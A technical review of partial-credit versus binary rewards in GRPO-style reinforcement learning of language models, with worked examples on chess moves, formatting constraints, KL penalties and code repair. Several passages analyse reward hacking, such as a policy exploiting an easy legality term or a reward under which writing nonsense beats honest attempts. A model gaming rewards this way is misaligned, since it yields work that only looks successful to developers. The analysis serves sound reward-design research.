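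With GRPO, the stall would appear as groups in which every output is the same near miss. If the policy writes one near miss 98% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain only that near miss and produce no update. But the theory leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within a group, so it may understate how quickly GRPO can move away from the near miss once it samples a valid output.

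### Do near misses carry valid answers with them?

The strongest defense of edit distance is that near misses are related to valid answers. "Nf4" and "Nf3" share most of their characters, so practice at producing one might help the model produce the other.

The theory can accommodate this by representing each output as a feature vector. The inner product of two outputs' vectors measures how far an update on one moves the other's logit. Each other output $z$ adds $\pi(z)A(z)$ times the inner product of its vector with $y$'s to the growth of $y$'s logit. A near miss with a positive advantage therefore raises the logit of any valid answer with similar features.

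Let $s$ be the similarity between "Nf3" and "Nf4", from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (indistinguishable). If all the vectors in the group above have length 1 and the malformed moves are unrelated to both of these, the push on the valid move is $1.67 + 1.91s$ under the graded reward and $2.65 - 1.51s$ under the binary one. The binary reward penalises the near misses, which also holds back anything similar to them.

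| Similarity $s$ | Push on Nf3, binary | Push on Nf3, graded | Nf3's lead over Nf4, binary | Nf3's lead over Nf4, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 1.67 | +4.16 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.63 | +2.08 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 3.39 | +0.42 | −0.02 |

Above a similarity of about 0.28, the graded reward raises the valid move's logit more than the binary reward does, so the reply is right that near misses can help raise a valid answer. But they don't help the valid answer pull ahead of the near misses themselves. In this group "Nf4" gains on "Nf3" at every similarity below 1, though by very little when the two are close. Both take probability from the malformed moves, and the near misses' advantage turns negative only when the malformed moves are nearly gone. High similarity then slows the separation under either reward, because an update to one output also moves the other. This would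 fit the film quotation experiment, where edit distance helped more with starting than with finishing.

Shang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a special case, in which an update on the near miss raises the valid answer's logit by more than the near miss's own. Credit for the near miss then does not increase the order of the training time. If the similarity is high enough, the credit is necessary. A policy trained with the lowest reward for the near miss never reaches a near-optimal average reward, because lowering the near miss's logit also lowers the valid answer's. The condition is demanding, and it is hard to tell whether a real model ever meets it for a particular pair of outputs. If the two vectors point in opposing directions, the stall lasts longer and can be permanent.

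The outputs of real language models are usually related. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings (the network's internal representations) of different responses were positive. But an increase shared by all outputs cancels out in the softmax, so partial credit helps only if the near miss resembles the valid answer more than the malformed outputs do.

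The same experiments give a reason to doubt that edit distance measures the right kind of similarity. When the two responses in a pair are similar, training the model against the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one. In one extreme case, training a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. Razin and colleagues tested which measures of similarity predicted this effect in ordinary preference data. A score based on hidden embeddings perfectly ranked groups of pairs by the size of the effect, while normalised edit distance did not predict it. Those responses were mostly ordinary prose, where edit distance is a poor measure of meaning, so it might do better on three-character chess moves. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a small edit distance implies high similarity inside the model.

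Experiments with GRPO provide more direct evidence. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each of many mathematics questions, made a single update with a binary reward, and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others lost it. When the update ignored the wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger. The smallest gains came on questions where wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends this analysis to models that use search tools and reaches the same conclusion about the similarity between wrong and right answers.

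Partial credit would reduce the penalty on such answers or turn it into a reward, so these results favour it, though neither work tested it. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most held back the correct ones, which improved results without rewarding any wrong answer as a whole.

Training on a near miss may also stop helping after a while. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), training on one response at first raises the probability of similar ones. As the model grows more confident in the trained response, this effect weakens, but all other responses are still pushed down because probabilities must sum to one. The probability of similar responses then starts to fall. If the trained response is "Nf4", for example, the probability of "Nf3" could rise for a while and fall later.

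### Where the error sits in the output

A language model writes from left to right, which affects the update in a way that edit distance doesn't capture. Suppose the model's next-character probabilities after each prefix can change independently and match the frequencies in the group. All three malformed moves have the wrong first character, so the update strongly raises the logit of "N" there. "Nf3" and "Nf4" differ only in the last character. At that point, the update compares one valid move with four near misses and no malformed moves, so it raises the logit of "3" by 0.96 and lowers that of "4" by the same amount. The policy therefore gets better at both starting with "Nf" and finishing with "3".

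If the pawn move "h4" replaces "Nf3" as the valid move and "Qh4" replaces each of the four near misses, the distance is still one edit and the rewards are unchanged. But the near misses now differ from the valid move at the first character, where they also differ from the malformed moves. At that character, "Q" gains 1.91 and "h" gains only 1.67.

An early error is therefore more likely than a late one to hold the policy at near misses, although edit distance gives both the same credit. A late error can also do this if worse outputs share the same prefix. If the malformed moves had been three copies of "Nf", "4" would have gained more than "3". The calculation also depends on the group containing a valid move, because otherwise nothing raises "3". A real network shares parameters across prefixes, so the calculation doesn't predict how a run will go, but it does give a reason to look at where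 near misses go wrong.

### Two constraints, one easier than the other

Shang and colleagues tested their theory by training language models to follow two formatting rules at once. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added a pair of constraints from IFBench, a collection of instructions that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward was either 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, or 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. A response that satisfies only one constraint corresponds to a near miss, although the reward doesn't use edit distance.

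When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. Both rewards tended to work well when the model started out about equally good at the two constraints. Llama and OLMo models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters behaved the same way.

The binary reward was unreliable, though. In the setting where partial credit stalled the Qwen model, binary training taught it both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses, and it varied even with a fixed random seed because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. A developer who can do only one run might reasonably prefer partial credit, which reliably teaches the easier constraint.

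The test also favored the binary reward, because it used 96 samples per prompt for this model. If 1% of responses satisfy both constraints, 38% of groups of 96 contain no successful response, compared with 92% of groups of eight. With groups of ordinary size, binary training would probably have failed more often.

Once every response in a group satisfies the easier constraint, the rewards are 0.5 and 1, which GRPO standardises to the same advantages as 0 and 1. Partial credit is then equivalent to a binary reward for the harder constraint, so the 0.5 alone can't explain why learning stalled with partial credit. If the policy still doesn't learn the harder constraint, responses that satisfy it must be too rare in the samples, either because they were rare to begin with or, as the theory predicts, because learning the easier constraint made them rarer.

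With some other constraint pairs, the model learned both constraints quickly under partial credit, even though it again started out satisfying one far more often than the other. With the binary reward, it sometimes learned both and sometimes learned neither, especially when it almost never satisfied both at the start. One such pair asked for a response that starts with a verb and for a count from 10 to 50 that prints only the multiples of 7. Unequal starting rates are therefore a warning sign that partial credit may hold the model at near misses, but they don't mean it will. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported ones that showed representative behaviour, so we can't tell from the results how common each outcome is.

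### A rule of thumb from the starting rates

The theory does suggest something to measure before training. Let $v$, $m$ and $b$ be the shares of valid outputs, near misses and worse outputs among the policy's samples. Put the reward on a scale where the worse outputs get 0 and valid ones get 1, and let $c$ be the credit for a near miss. For "Nf4" in the group above, $c$ is about 0.58, because 0.167 lies 58% of the way from −1 to 1. Treat each kind of output as if it were a single output, unrelated to the others. The valid output's logit grows faster than the near miss's when $v$ times its advantage exceeds $m$ times the near miss's advantage, which works out as

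$$v \;>\; \frac{c\,m\,b}{b + 2(1-c)\,m}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $cm$, so as a simple and cautious rule, partial credit is unlikely to trap the policy if **the starting rate of valid outputs exceeds the rate of near misses multiplied by their credit**. If the condition holds at the start, it continues to hold in this simplified model, because the worse outputs keep becoming rarer relative to the near misses as long as the near misses become more common.

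The chess group narrowly fails the exact test because its valid share is 12.5%, below the threshold of 13.8%. Equivalently, the valid move gets 1.67, while the repeated near miss gets 1.91 in total. If the four near misses were unrelated moves instead of copies of one, each would get only 0.48 and the valid move would outgrow them all. The number of near misses therefore matters less than whether their probabilities rise together.

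When nearly all outputs are near misses, the condition depends only on the ratio of valid to worse outputs, which must exceed $c/(2(1-c))$. Mei and Osband (2026) give an equivalent formula in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. They also show that with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and respective starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary training needed over 7,000 iterations to escape a bad start.

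| Reward for a near miss | Credit $c$ | Valid share that is enough if 20% are near misses | Valid outputs needed per worse output if nearly all are near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, one edit away, $\tau=2$ | 0.40 | 8% | 0.34 |
| One of two constraints | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Chess, "Nf4" | 0.58 | 12% | 0.70 |
| Middling output in the simulation | 0.90 | 18% | 4.5 |

Partial credit that fails the test may still be worth using when valid outputs are very rare, because learning slowly from near misses may be better than not learning to produce them at all.

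Experiments support the direction of the rule better than its exact numbers. The rule fits the constraint pairs that stalled but not those that went the other way. On Countdown puzzles with four or fewer numbers, the starting model was right 33% of the time, above the 27% that would be enough under the rule even if every failure were one edit from correct. The graded runs improved, as the rule predicts, but trailed the baseline on single attempts. The film quotation is probably a counterexample, because the model rarely produced it and near misses earned almost full credit, yet edit distance beat the binary reward.

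Even a low partial credit can hurt training. In *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Reward from these programs rose faster than reward from correct ones, and the trained models solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct programs.

Another option is to change the update instead of the credit. When training pushes a malformed output down, the freed probability goes to the other outputs in proportion to the probability they already have, so most of it goes to a dominant near miss. Mei and Osband propose giving less weight to outputs that are both rare and worse than average. In the extreme version, the update ignores every output with a negative advantage, and they prove that this removes the trap when outputs are unrelated. They also construct a counterexample in which shared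 parameters leave the method stuck. With a small neural network on an image task, it still recovered faster than ordinary training. But when Deng and colleagues dropped all negative advantages from GRPO with a binary reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model's average score on mathematics tests fell by 1.3%.

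## Reward range, spacing and scaling

The credit $c$ in the rule of thumb is a near miss's position between worse outputs and valid ones. $c$ is the same whether the reward runs from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and so are GRPO's advantages.

### Shifting and stretching a reward

Suppose a trainer replaces every reward $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The group's mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

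$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i.$$

The chess reward ranges from −1.5 to 1. Adding 1.5 and dividing by 2.5 rescales it to between 0 and 1 without changing any advantage. Here is a group of four first moves scored on both scales.

| Output | Original reward | Rescaled reward | GRPO advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nf3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.45 |
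| Nf4 | 0.17 | 0.67 | +0.19 |
| Qh5 | −0.17 | 0.53 | −0.32 |
| Nf | −0.83 | 0.27 | −1.33 |

A negative reward therefore does not by itself lower an output's probability. "Nf" loses probability here because the other three outputs scored higher, and it would gain probability if they had all scored −1.5.

The invariance holds only if the same change is applied to every reward. Adding 0.5 only to the rewards for illegal moves can change the advantages, and the formula and text in the chess paper differ in this way. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator also breaks the invariance slightly, but this matters only if the rewards are nearly identical.

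The update depends on the order of the grades, their relative spacing and which of them appear in the group. The advantages below are for the earlier group of one valid move, four copies of a near miss and three malformed moves. Malformed moves get 0, the valid move gets 1, and the credit for the near miss varies.

| Credit $c$ for the near miss | Valid | Near miss, each | Malformed, each |
|---|---|---|---|
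| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.25 | +2.45 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| 0.9 | +0.95 | +0.73 | −1.29 |

The near miss gains probability when $c$ exceeds $v/(v+b)$, where $v$ and $b$ are the numbers of valid and worse outputs. In this example, the threshold is 1/4. A low $c$ therefore makes near misses stop gaining probability earlier in training, whatever the range of the reward.

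### When a group has only two scores

If $k$ of the $G$ outputs have the higher of two scores and the rest have the lower one, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

When rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, an output that scores higher than seven tied ones always gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, whether the gap is a full point or a hundredth of a point.

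Suppose seven of eight first moves are near misses such as "Nf4", which score 0.167, and the eighth is "Nxf3". That move is illegal because the "x" marks a capture and f3 is empty, but deleting the "x" makes it legal. Like "Nf4", it is one edit from a legal move, but it has four characters instead of three, so its normalised distance is 1/4 instead of 1/3 and its reward is 0.25. GRPO then gives it an advantage of +2.65, which is the largest possible in a group of eight and the same as a valid move would get among seven failures.

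| Group of eight | Output that stands out | Its GRPO advantage | Its RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid move, seven failures at 0 | Nf3 | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| One valid move, seven near misses at 0.167 | Nf3 | +2.65 | +0.83 |
| One near miss at 0.25, seven at 0.167 | Nxf3 | +2.65 | +0.08 |
| As above, but "e" (−1) replaces one of the seven | Nxf3 | +0.56 | +0.25 |

In the last row, a single malformed output widens the spread so much that "Nxf3" loses four fifths of its GRPO advantage. The amplification is therefore strongest once malformed outputs disappear and only near misses remain. At that stage, small differences in edit distance also give the model the least information about the rules.

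Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that the same loss of information occurs when several rewards are summed. With two outputs and two rewards of 0 or 1 each, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give the same pair of advantages, although earning both rewards is a greater achievement than earning only one.

### Leaving out the division

RLOO avoids this amplification because it doesn't divide by the spread. Neither does Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives from GRPO by removing two divisions. The first is the division by the standard deviation, and removing it leaves the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor. The second is the division of each output's loss by its length. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one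 of 100, so the policy can learn to write longer wrong answers. It also gives short near misses a larger boost per token than long ones, which would matter more for programs than for chess moves.

Without the division, the scale of the reward matters again, so doubling every reward doubles every update. Common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant factor like this, but they do not equalise the prompts within a batch, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.08 has much less influence than one whose rewards differ by 1. A designer of partial credit would usually want this.

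Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when rewards are binary. Bay and Yearick explain that, with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, which gives extra weight to prompts where $p$ is close to 0 or 1. On the Big-Math problems, the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled.

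*What Broke & Why* overstates the problem when it describes this extra weight as a bias towards almost-decided prompts at the expense of evenly split ones. Evenly split groups still produce the largest updates, other things being equal. For partial credit, the better objection is that GRPO cannot distinguish a rare success from a rare failure that is slightly nearer to a valid answer.

Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO differ little in accuracy in experiments on mathematics. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a binary reward and found that Dr. GRPO mainly shortened the incorrect answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 52.9% and 54.4% for two Dr. GRPO runs and 52.6% for standard GRPO, using a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. This gap is no larger than the one between random seeds.

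With several rewards, leaving out the division can do serious harm. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to make tool calls, adding a format reward of 0 or 1 to a correctness reward with a range six times as wide. With standard GRPO, the model produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time. Without the division, it averaged 0% over five runs, while accuracy hardly changed. A likely reason is that when outputs tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division amplifies that difference. Without it, the difference stays small next to the differences in correctness from other prompts. The model may therefore learn the format here because of the same amplification that is harmful for "Nxf3".

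### Normalising each part separately

When rewards are added before they are standardised, the one that varies most can dominate the total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, cites this problem in explaining its choice of training method. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) instead standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then standardises the totals across the whole batch.

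In the group with one valid move and four near misses, the chess reward's syntax term has a variance of 0.23, and its legality term has a variance of 0.10. The last column below shows the result of applying GDPO to this group as if it were the whole batch.

| Output | Syntax term | Legality term | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf3 (one) | 0 | 1 | +1.67 | +1.91 |
| Nf4 (four) | 0 | 0.167 | +0.48 each | +0.37 each |
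| e, d, c | −1 | 0 | −1.20 each | −1.13 each |

Under GDPO, the four near misses have a total advantage of 1.47, which is now lower than the valid move's because the syntax penalty no longer outweighs legality. No one has tested GDPO on this chess reward, so this comparison shows only the direction of the effect.

GDPO doesn't help the group with "Nxf3". All eight moves are well formed, so the syntax term is constant, and standardising the legality term alone gives "Nxf3" the same +2.65. The batch step divides every group's advantages by the same number, so it doesn't restore the original gap. Making edit distance a separate reward would be worse, because small differences in distance would then count as much as the difference between valid and invalid.

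On tool calls, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and produced correct formatting 81% of the time, compared with 76%. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting.

### Where a KL penalty stops

A KL penalty makes the scale of the reward matter in another way. If the trainer doesn't standardise rewards, one can work out exactly which policy the objective favours. For a single prompt, the problem is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to one and maximise

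$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

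Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, and that factor cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the range of the reward.

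At the optimum, the odds of a near miss against a valid output are the reference odds times $\exp((r_{\text{near}} - r_{\text{valid}})/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model writes near misses 50 times as often as valid outputs and writes nothing else, so near misses make up about 98% of its outputs. If valid outputs earn 1, the share of near misses at the optimum is $\frac{50\exp((r_{\text{near}} - 1)/\beta)}{1 + 50\exp((r_{\text{near}} - 1)/\beta)}$.

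| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Near misses earn 0 | Near misses earn 0.167 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 90% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, partial credit makes near misses five times as common, but they are still rare. At $\beta = 0.5$, the KL penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference model that near misses are the majority even if they earn no credit. They stay in the majority when $\beta$ exceeds the reward gap divided by $\log 50$, a threshold of 0.26 without partial credit and 0.21 with it. With the usual coefficients of 0.1 or less, the KL penalty does not explain why a policy would keep writing near misses. But the formula gives only the final policy, and training can produce near misses for a very long time before reaching it.

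GRPO has a different end point because it standardises the rewards but not the penalty. If the policy writes only near misses and valid outputs, the two-score result applies, so GRPO reaches the same end point whether near misses earn 0 or 0.167. For large groups, the end point is where the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ equals the slope of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$, about 48% of outputs are still near misses, and at $\beta = 0.1$ practically none are.

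Lowering $\beta$ to get rid of near misses could also reduce the variety of valid outputs. In the formula, valid outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference model. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, and that training with a small $\beta$ then tends to concentrate the model on a few valid outputs, though this prediction is only qualitative.

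### Sums and gates

Many rewards combine several checks, most simply as a weighted sum. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on chess positions with a reward that added 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. An output can pass each check only if it passes the one before, so the total is always 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1, and an illegal move earns at most 0.1.

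They also tried other spacings in preliminary runs from the same starting model. When only top moves were rewarded, the policy's randomness collapsed quickly. Giving 0.2 for legality, 0.8 for a top move and nothing for format led to no clear improvement. The full ladder led to steady gains, which supports giving some credit for intermediate steps. It doesn't support credit for edit distance, because all illegal moves in the right format got the same score.

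Another version replaced the two upper steps with a continuous score, from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. The model then chose legal moves 84% of the time without being given a list of them, up from 57% before reinforcement learning. But it chose a top-three move only 11% of the time, down from 30%. With 30 legal moves, this score puts the best move only 0.03 above the second best, and the policy could earn about half the maximum reward by playing an average legal move. The run used 10,000 training positions, compared with 56,000 for the final model, which confounds the comparison with the ladder, but the share of top-three moves fell during the run.

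A gate works differently from a sum in that an output must pass one check before the others can earn it anything. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, used one to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Illegal moves, unreadable answers and false claims of checkmate all score −1. A correct checkmate scores +1, and any other legal move scores

$$\exp(-\text{centipawn loss}/120),$$

so a move that loses 120 centipawns earns 0.37. An earlier version added a legality term to a quality term. The policy exploited the easy legality term, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning.

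Kshirsagar credits the gate with fixing this, but the invariance result complicates that explanation. Suppose the additive version gave $w$ points for legality and scored quality only for legal moves. An illegal move would earn 0 and a legal one $w + q$, where $q$ is its quality. Subtracting $w$ from both rewards gives $-w$ and $q$. With $w = 1$, these are the gated rewards, so GRPO would compute the same advantages for both versions.

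The weight on legality could be the deciding factor. For example, a group might contain one illegal move and three legal ones that lose about 13, 83 and 276 centipawns, which gives the legal moves qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Move | Advantage if $w=1$ (same as the gate) | Advantage if $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | −1.59 | −1.72 |
| Legal, quality 0.9 | +1.09 | +0.74 |
| Legal, quality 0.5 | +0.53 | +0.57 |
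| Legal, quality 0.1 | −0.04 | +0.41 |

With the heavier weight, the bad legal move gains probability almost as fast as the middling one. This could produce the decline in quality that Kshirsagar saw, and a smaller weight would have fixed it without a gate. A gate matters when an output that fails the check could otherwise earn points from the other reward terms, as malformed chess moves do when they get credit for edit distance.

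The gated reward raised the share of legal moves from 38% to 52% on 100 test positions and eliminated 28 false claims of checkmate. When training started from a version of the model that does part of its reasoning in hidden vectors, the share rose from 48% to 61%. The model agreed with Stockfish's best move 9–10% of the time throughout, so the gate may have protected move quality but did not improve it. The gate gives no credit for near misses, which was workable here because legal moves were already common. At 38% legality, all four moves in a group would be illegal only about 15% of the time for an average position.

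The GDPO experiments give more direct evidence for gates. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and an easier one for staying under a length limit. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Adding a gate, so that only correct answers could earn the length reward, had a much larger effect. On problems from the AIME competition, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. The gate therefore shifted training toward correctness and away from the length limit, although with GRPO it slightly lowered accuracy on some easier tests.

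Partial credit can't require a valid output, because it is meant for invalid ones. It has to require something easier, such as output that parses or, in an arithmetic puzzle, uses the right numbers.

### Keeping failures below valid outputs

The best near miss has to score below the worst valid output, however the parts of the reward are combined. Otherwise, a group can contain a valid output with a negative advantage, and training will shift probability from that output to failures. With no KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward would then produce only the near miss.

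When a reward adds points for presentation to points for accuracy, a near miss can outscore a correct answer. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, reward answers to grade-school mathematics problems with 4 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for one within 10% of it, and up to 3.5 for presentation (formatting and visible working). A correct answer with no tags or marked steps gets 4.1, less than the 5.0 for a wrong answer within 10% that is perfectly presented. In a group of four, the size they used, one such correct answer among three of these near misses would have an advantage of −1.73. Their models did not get worse at the task, perhaps because correct answers usually also had good formatting. Capping the presentation points at less than 2.5, the gap between a correct answer and a close one, would remove the problem.

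The rule is easy to overlook when valid outputs are also graded. Kshirsagar's reward gives a legal blunder barely more than 0, so adding the original chess reward's credit of $0.5 - d$ for illegal moves would put the illegal move "Nf4", at 0.17, above the blunder. A credit of $-d$ would preserve the order, with illegal moves between −1 and 0 and legal ones above 0. The gap between a near miss and a blunder would still be small, so a developer who cares mostly about legality might add a constant to the reward for all legal moves.

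Rewards also need to rank failures against each other. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write plans for teams of video game characters, and penalised types of failure differently. The penalty is 0.1 for a plan that the program can't parse, 0.3 for one that refers to something nonexistent, and 1.0 for a deadlock, in which characters wait for each other forever. Running out of time carries no penalty. Plans also earn up to 0.25 for suitable length, up to 0.15 for the share of actions completed, and 0.45 plus a speed bonus for success. The main text describes syntax errors as heavily penalised, but according to the appendix, training used the numbers given here.

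| Outcome, for a plan of ideal length | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Success | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Out of time | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Completely unparseable | 0.15 |
| Refers to something that doesn't exist | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Deadlock | −0.75 to −0.60 |

An unparseable reply of the right length therefore earns more than a readable plan with a wrong reference, and far more than one that ends in deadlock. This can make it pay not to try. If a safe failure earns $s$, a failed attempt earns $f$ and a success earns $v$, an honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success exceeds

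$$\frac{s-f}{v-f}.$$

If nonsense of the right length earns $s = 0.15$ and a successful attempt earns $v = 0.9$, an attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is large enough. That chance must exceed 17% if failed attempts earn $f = 0$, and 53% if they end in deadlock and earn $f = -0.7$. A weak model would therefore do better on hard tasks by writing nonsense. The original chess reward avoids this because it scores every malformed move below every well-formed illegal one, so $s$ is always less than $f$ and attempting the task is always better.

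The model trained by You and colleagues apparently avoided this problem. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate in the game *Honor of Kings* from 79.0% to 86.3%. It had already learned the plan format from examples, so it probably wrote too few unparseable plans for training to reinforce them. A model that started reinforcement learning without that preparation would be more likely to have the problem.

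## Graded against binary rewards in code, tool calls and database queries

Most practical tasks have too many valid answers to list, so researchers have mostly used two substitutes for distance to the nearest one. One is similarity to a single reference answer, usually written by a person. The other is a reward that rises with each stage the output completes, such as parsing, running and passing tests. Neither measures distance to the nearest valid answer, so experiments with them test partial credit in general more than they test edit distance.

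### Repairing code by resembling a reference patch

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix bugs in real software. Each training example contains a bug report, the relevant files and the patch (the set of code changes) that the project's developers accepted. Running every project's tests would have taken a lot of computation, and many projects have no ready-made environment for it, so the reward compares the text of the model's patch with that of the developers' patch. A badly formatted answer gets −1. Any other answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a function in Python's standard library.

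This function is closely related to edit distance. It finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and divides twice the number of matched characters by the combined length. If the reference answer to an arithmetic puzzle is "3\*5+7", the wrong answer "3\*5-7" scores 0.8, while the correct answer "7+5\*3" scores 0.2 because the function matches only one character. Without test results to override this score, a correct but unusual answer can score far below a wrong one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring equivalent fixes.

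They also trained a version with an exact-match reward, which gives 1 to a patch identical to the developers' and 0 to any other well-formed patch. Both versions learned the format about equally well, but the similarity reward led to better repairs. The exact-match version used the same set-up as the main run, which lasted 1,600 steps with 16 samples per problem. Its average reward was still about zero when training ended, so the well-formed patches in almost every group must have received the same reward.

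Partial credit clearly beat exact match here, but exact match is a weak baseline because it rejects correct fixes that differ from the reference. A binary reward based on running tests would accept any fix that passed them, and the experiment doesn't show whether a similarity reward would do better than that.

The improvement over the starting model also needs careful interpretation. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files to edit and asked it to write one patch for each of 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

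| Model | Correct format | Issues fixed | Fixed, as a share of correctly formatted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Most of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% could come from learning the format, since the starting model's well-formed patches already worked 44% of the time. That figure would overstate its repair ability if it managed the format mainly on easier issues. The fine-tuned model and the exact-match version formatted their patches about as well as the model trained on similarity but fixed fewer issues, which is better evidence that the similarity reward taught something about repair.

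### Programs that climb a ladder

When tests are available, a program can earn credit for getting part of the way to passing them. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, found that around a quarter of failed programs in their benchmark printed nothing, often because the code computed a value but never printed it. Their reward gives such programs partial credit. A program scores 0 if it has a syntax error, 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing $k$ of $T$ tests gives $0.6 + 0.4k/T$. The total reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score.

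There is very little evidence that the graded reward works. Sijwali and Saha tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 20 prompts. After supervised training alone, 45% of its programs parsed. One reinforcement learning run raised this to 60%, while two others lowered it to 15% and 25%. Programs from the best run passed at least one test on one prompt, and those from the other runs passed none. Sijwali and Saha list a comparison with a binary reward as future work.

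The reported average rewards don't fit the ladder either. Every program received the full security score, which contributes 0.4. If 45% of programs parse, the ladder should add at least $0.6 \times 0.45 \times 0.2 = 0.054$, which would bring the average to at least 0.454, but the reported average is 0.40. That figure would fit a reward that counts only tests passed, so it is unclear which reward the evaluation used.

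Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, ran a much better experiment. They trained Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on KodCode, a collection of programming problems with tests, using groups of eight samples and three random seeds per setting. Their reward has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- the share of syntactic units, such as statements and functions, that contain no syntax error, weighted by length
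- whether the program runs successfully
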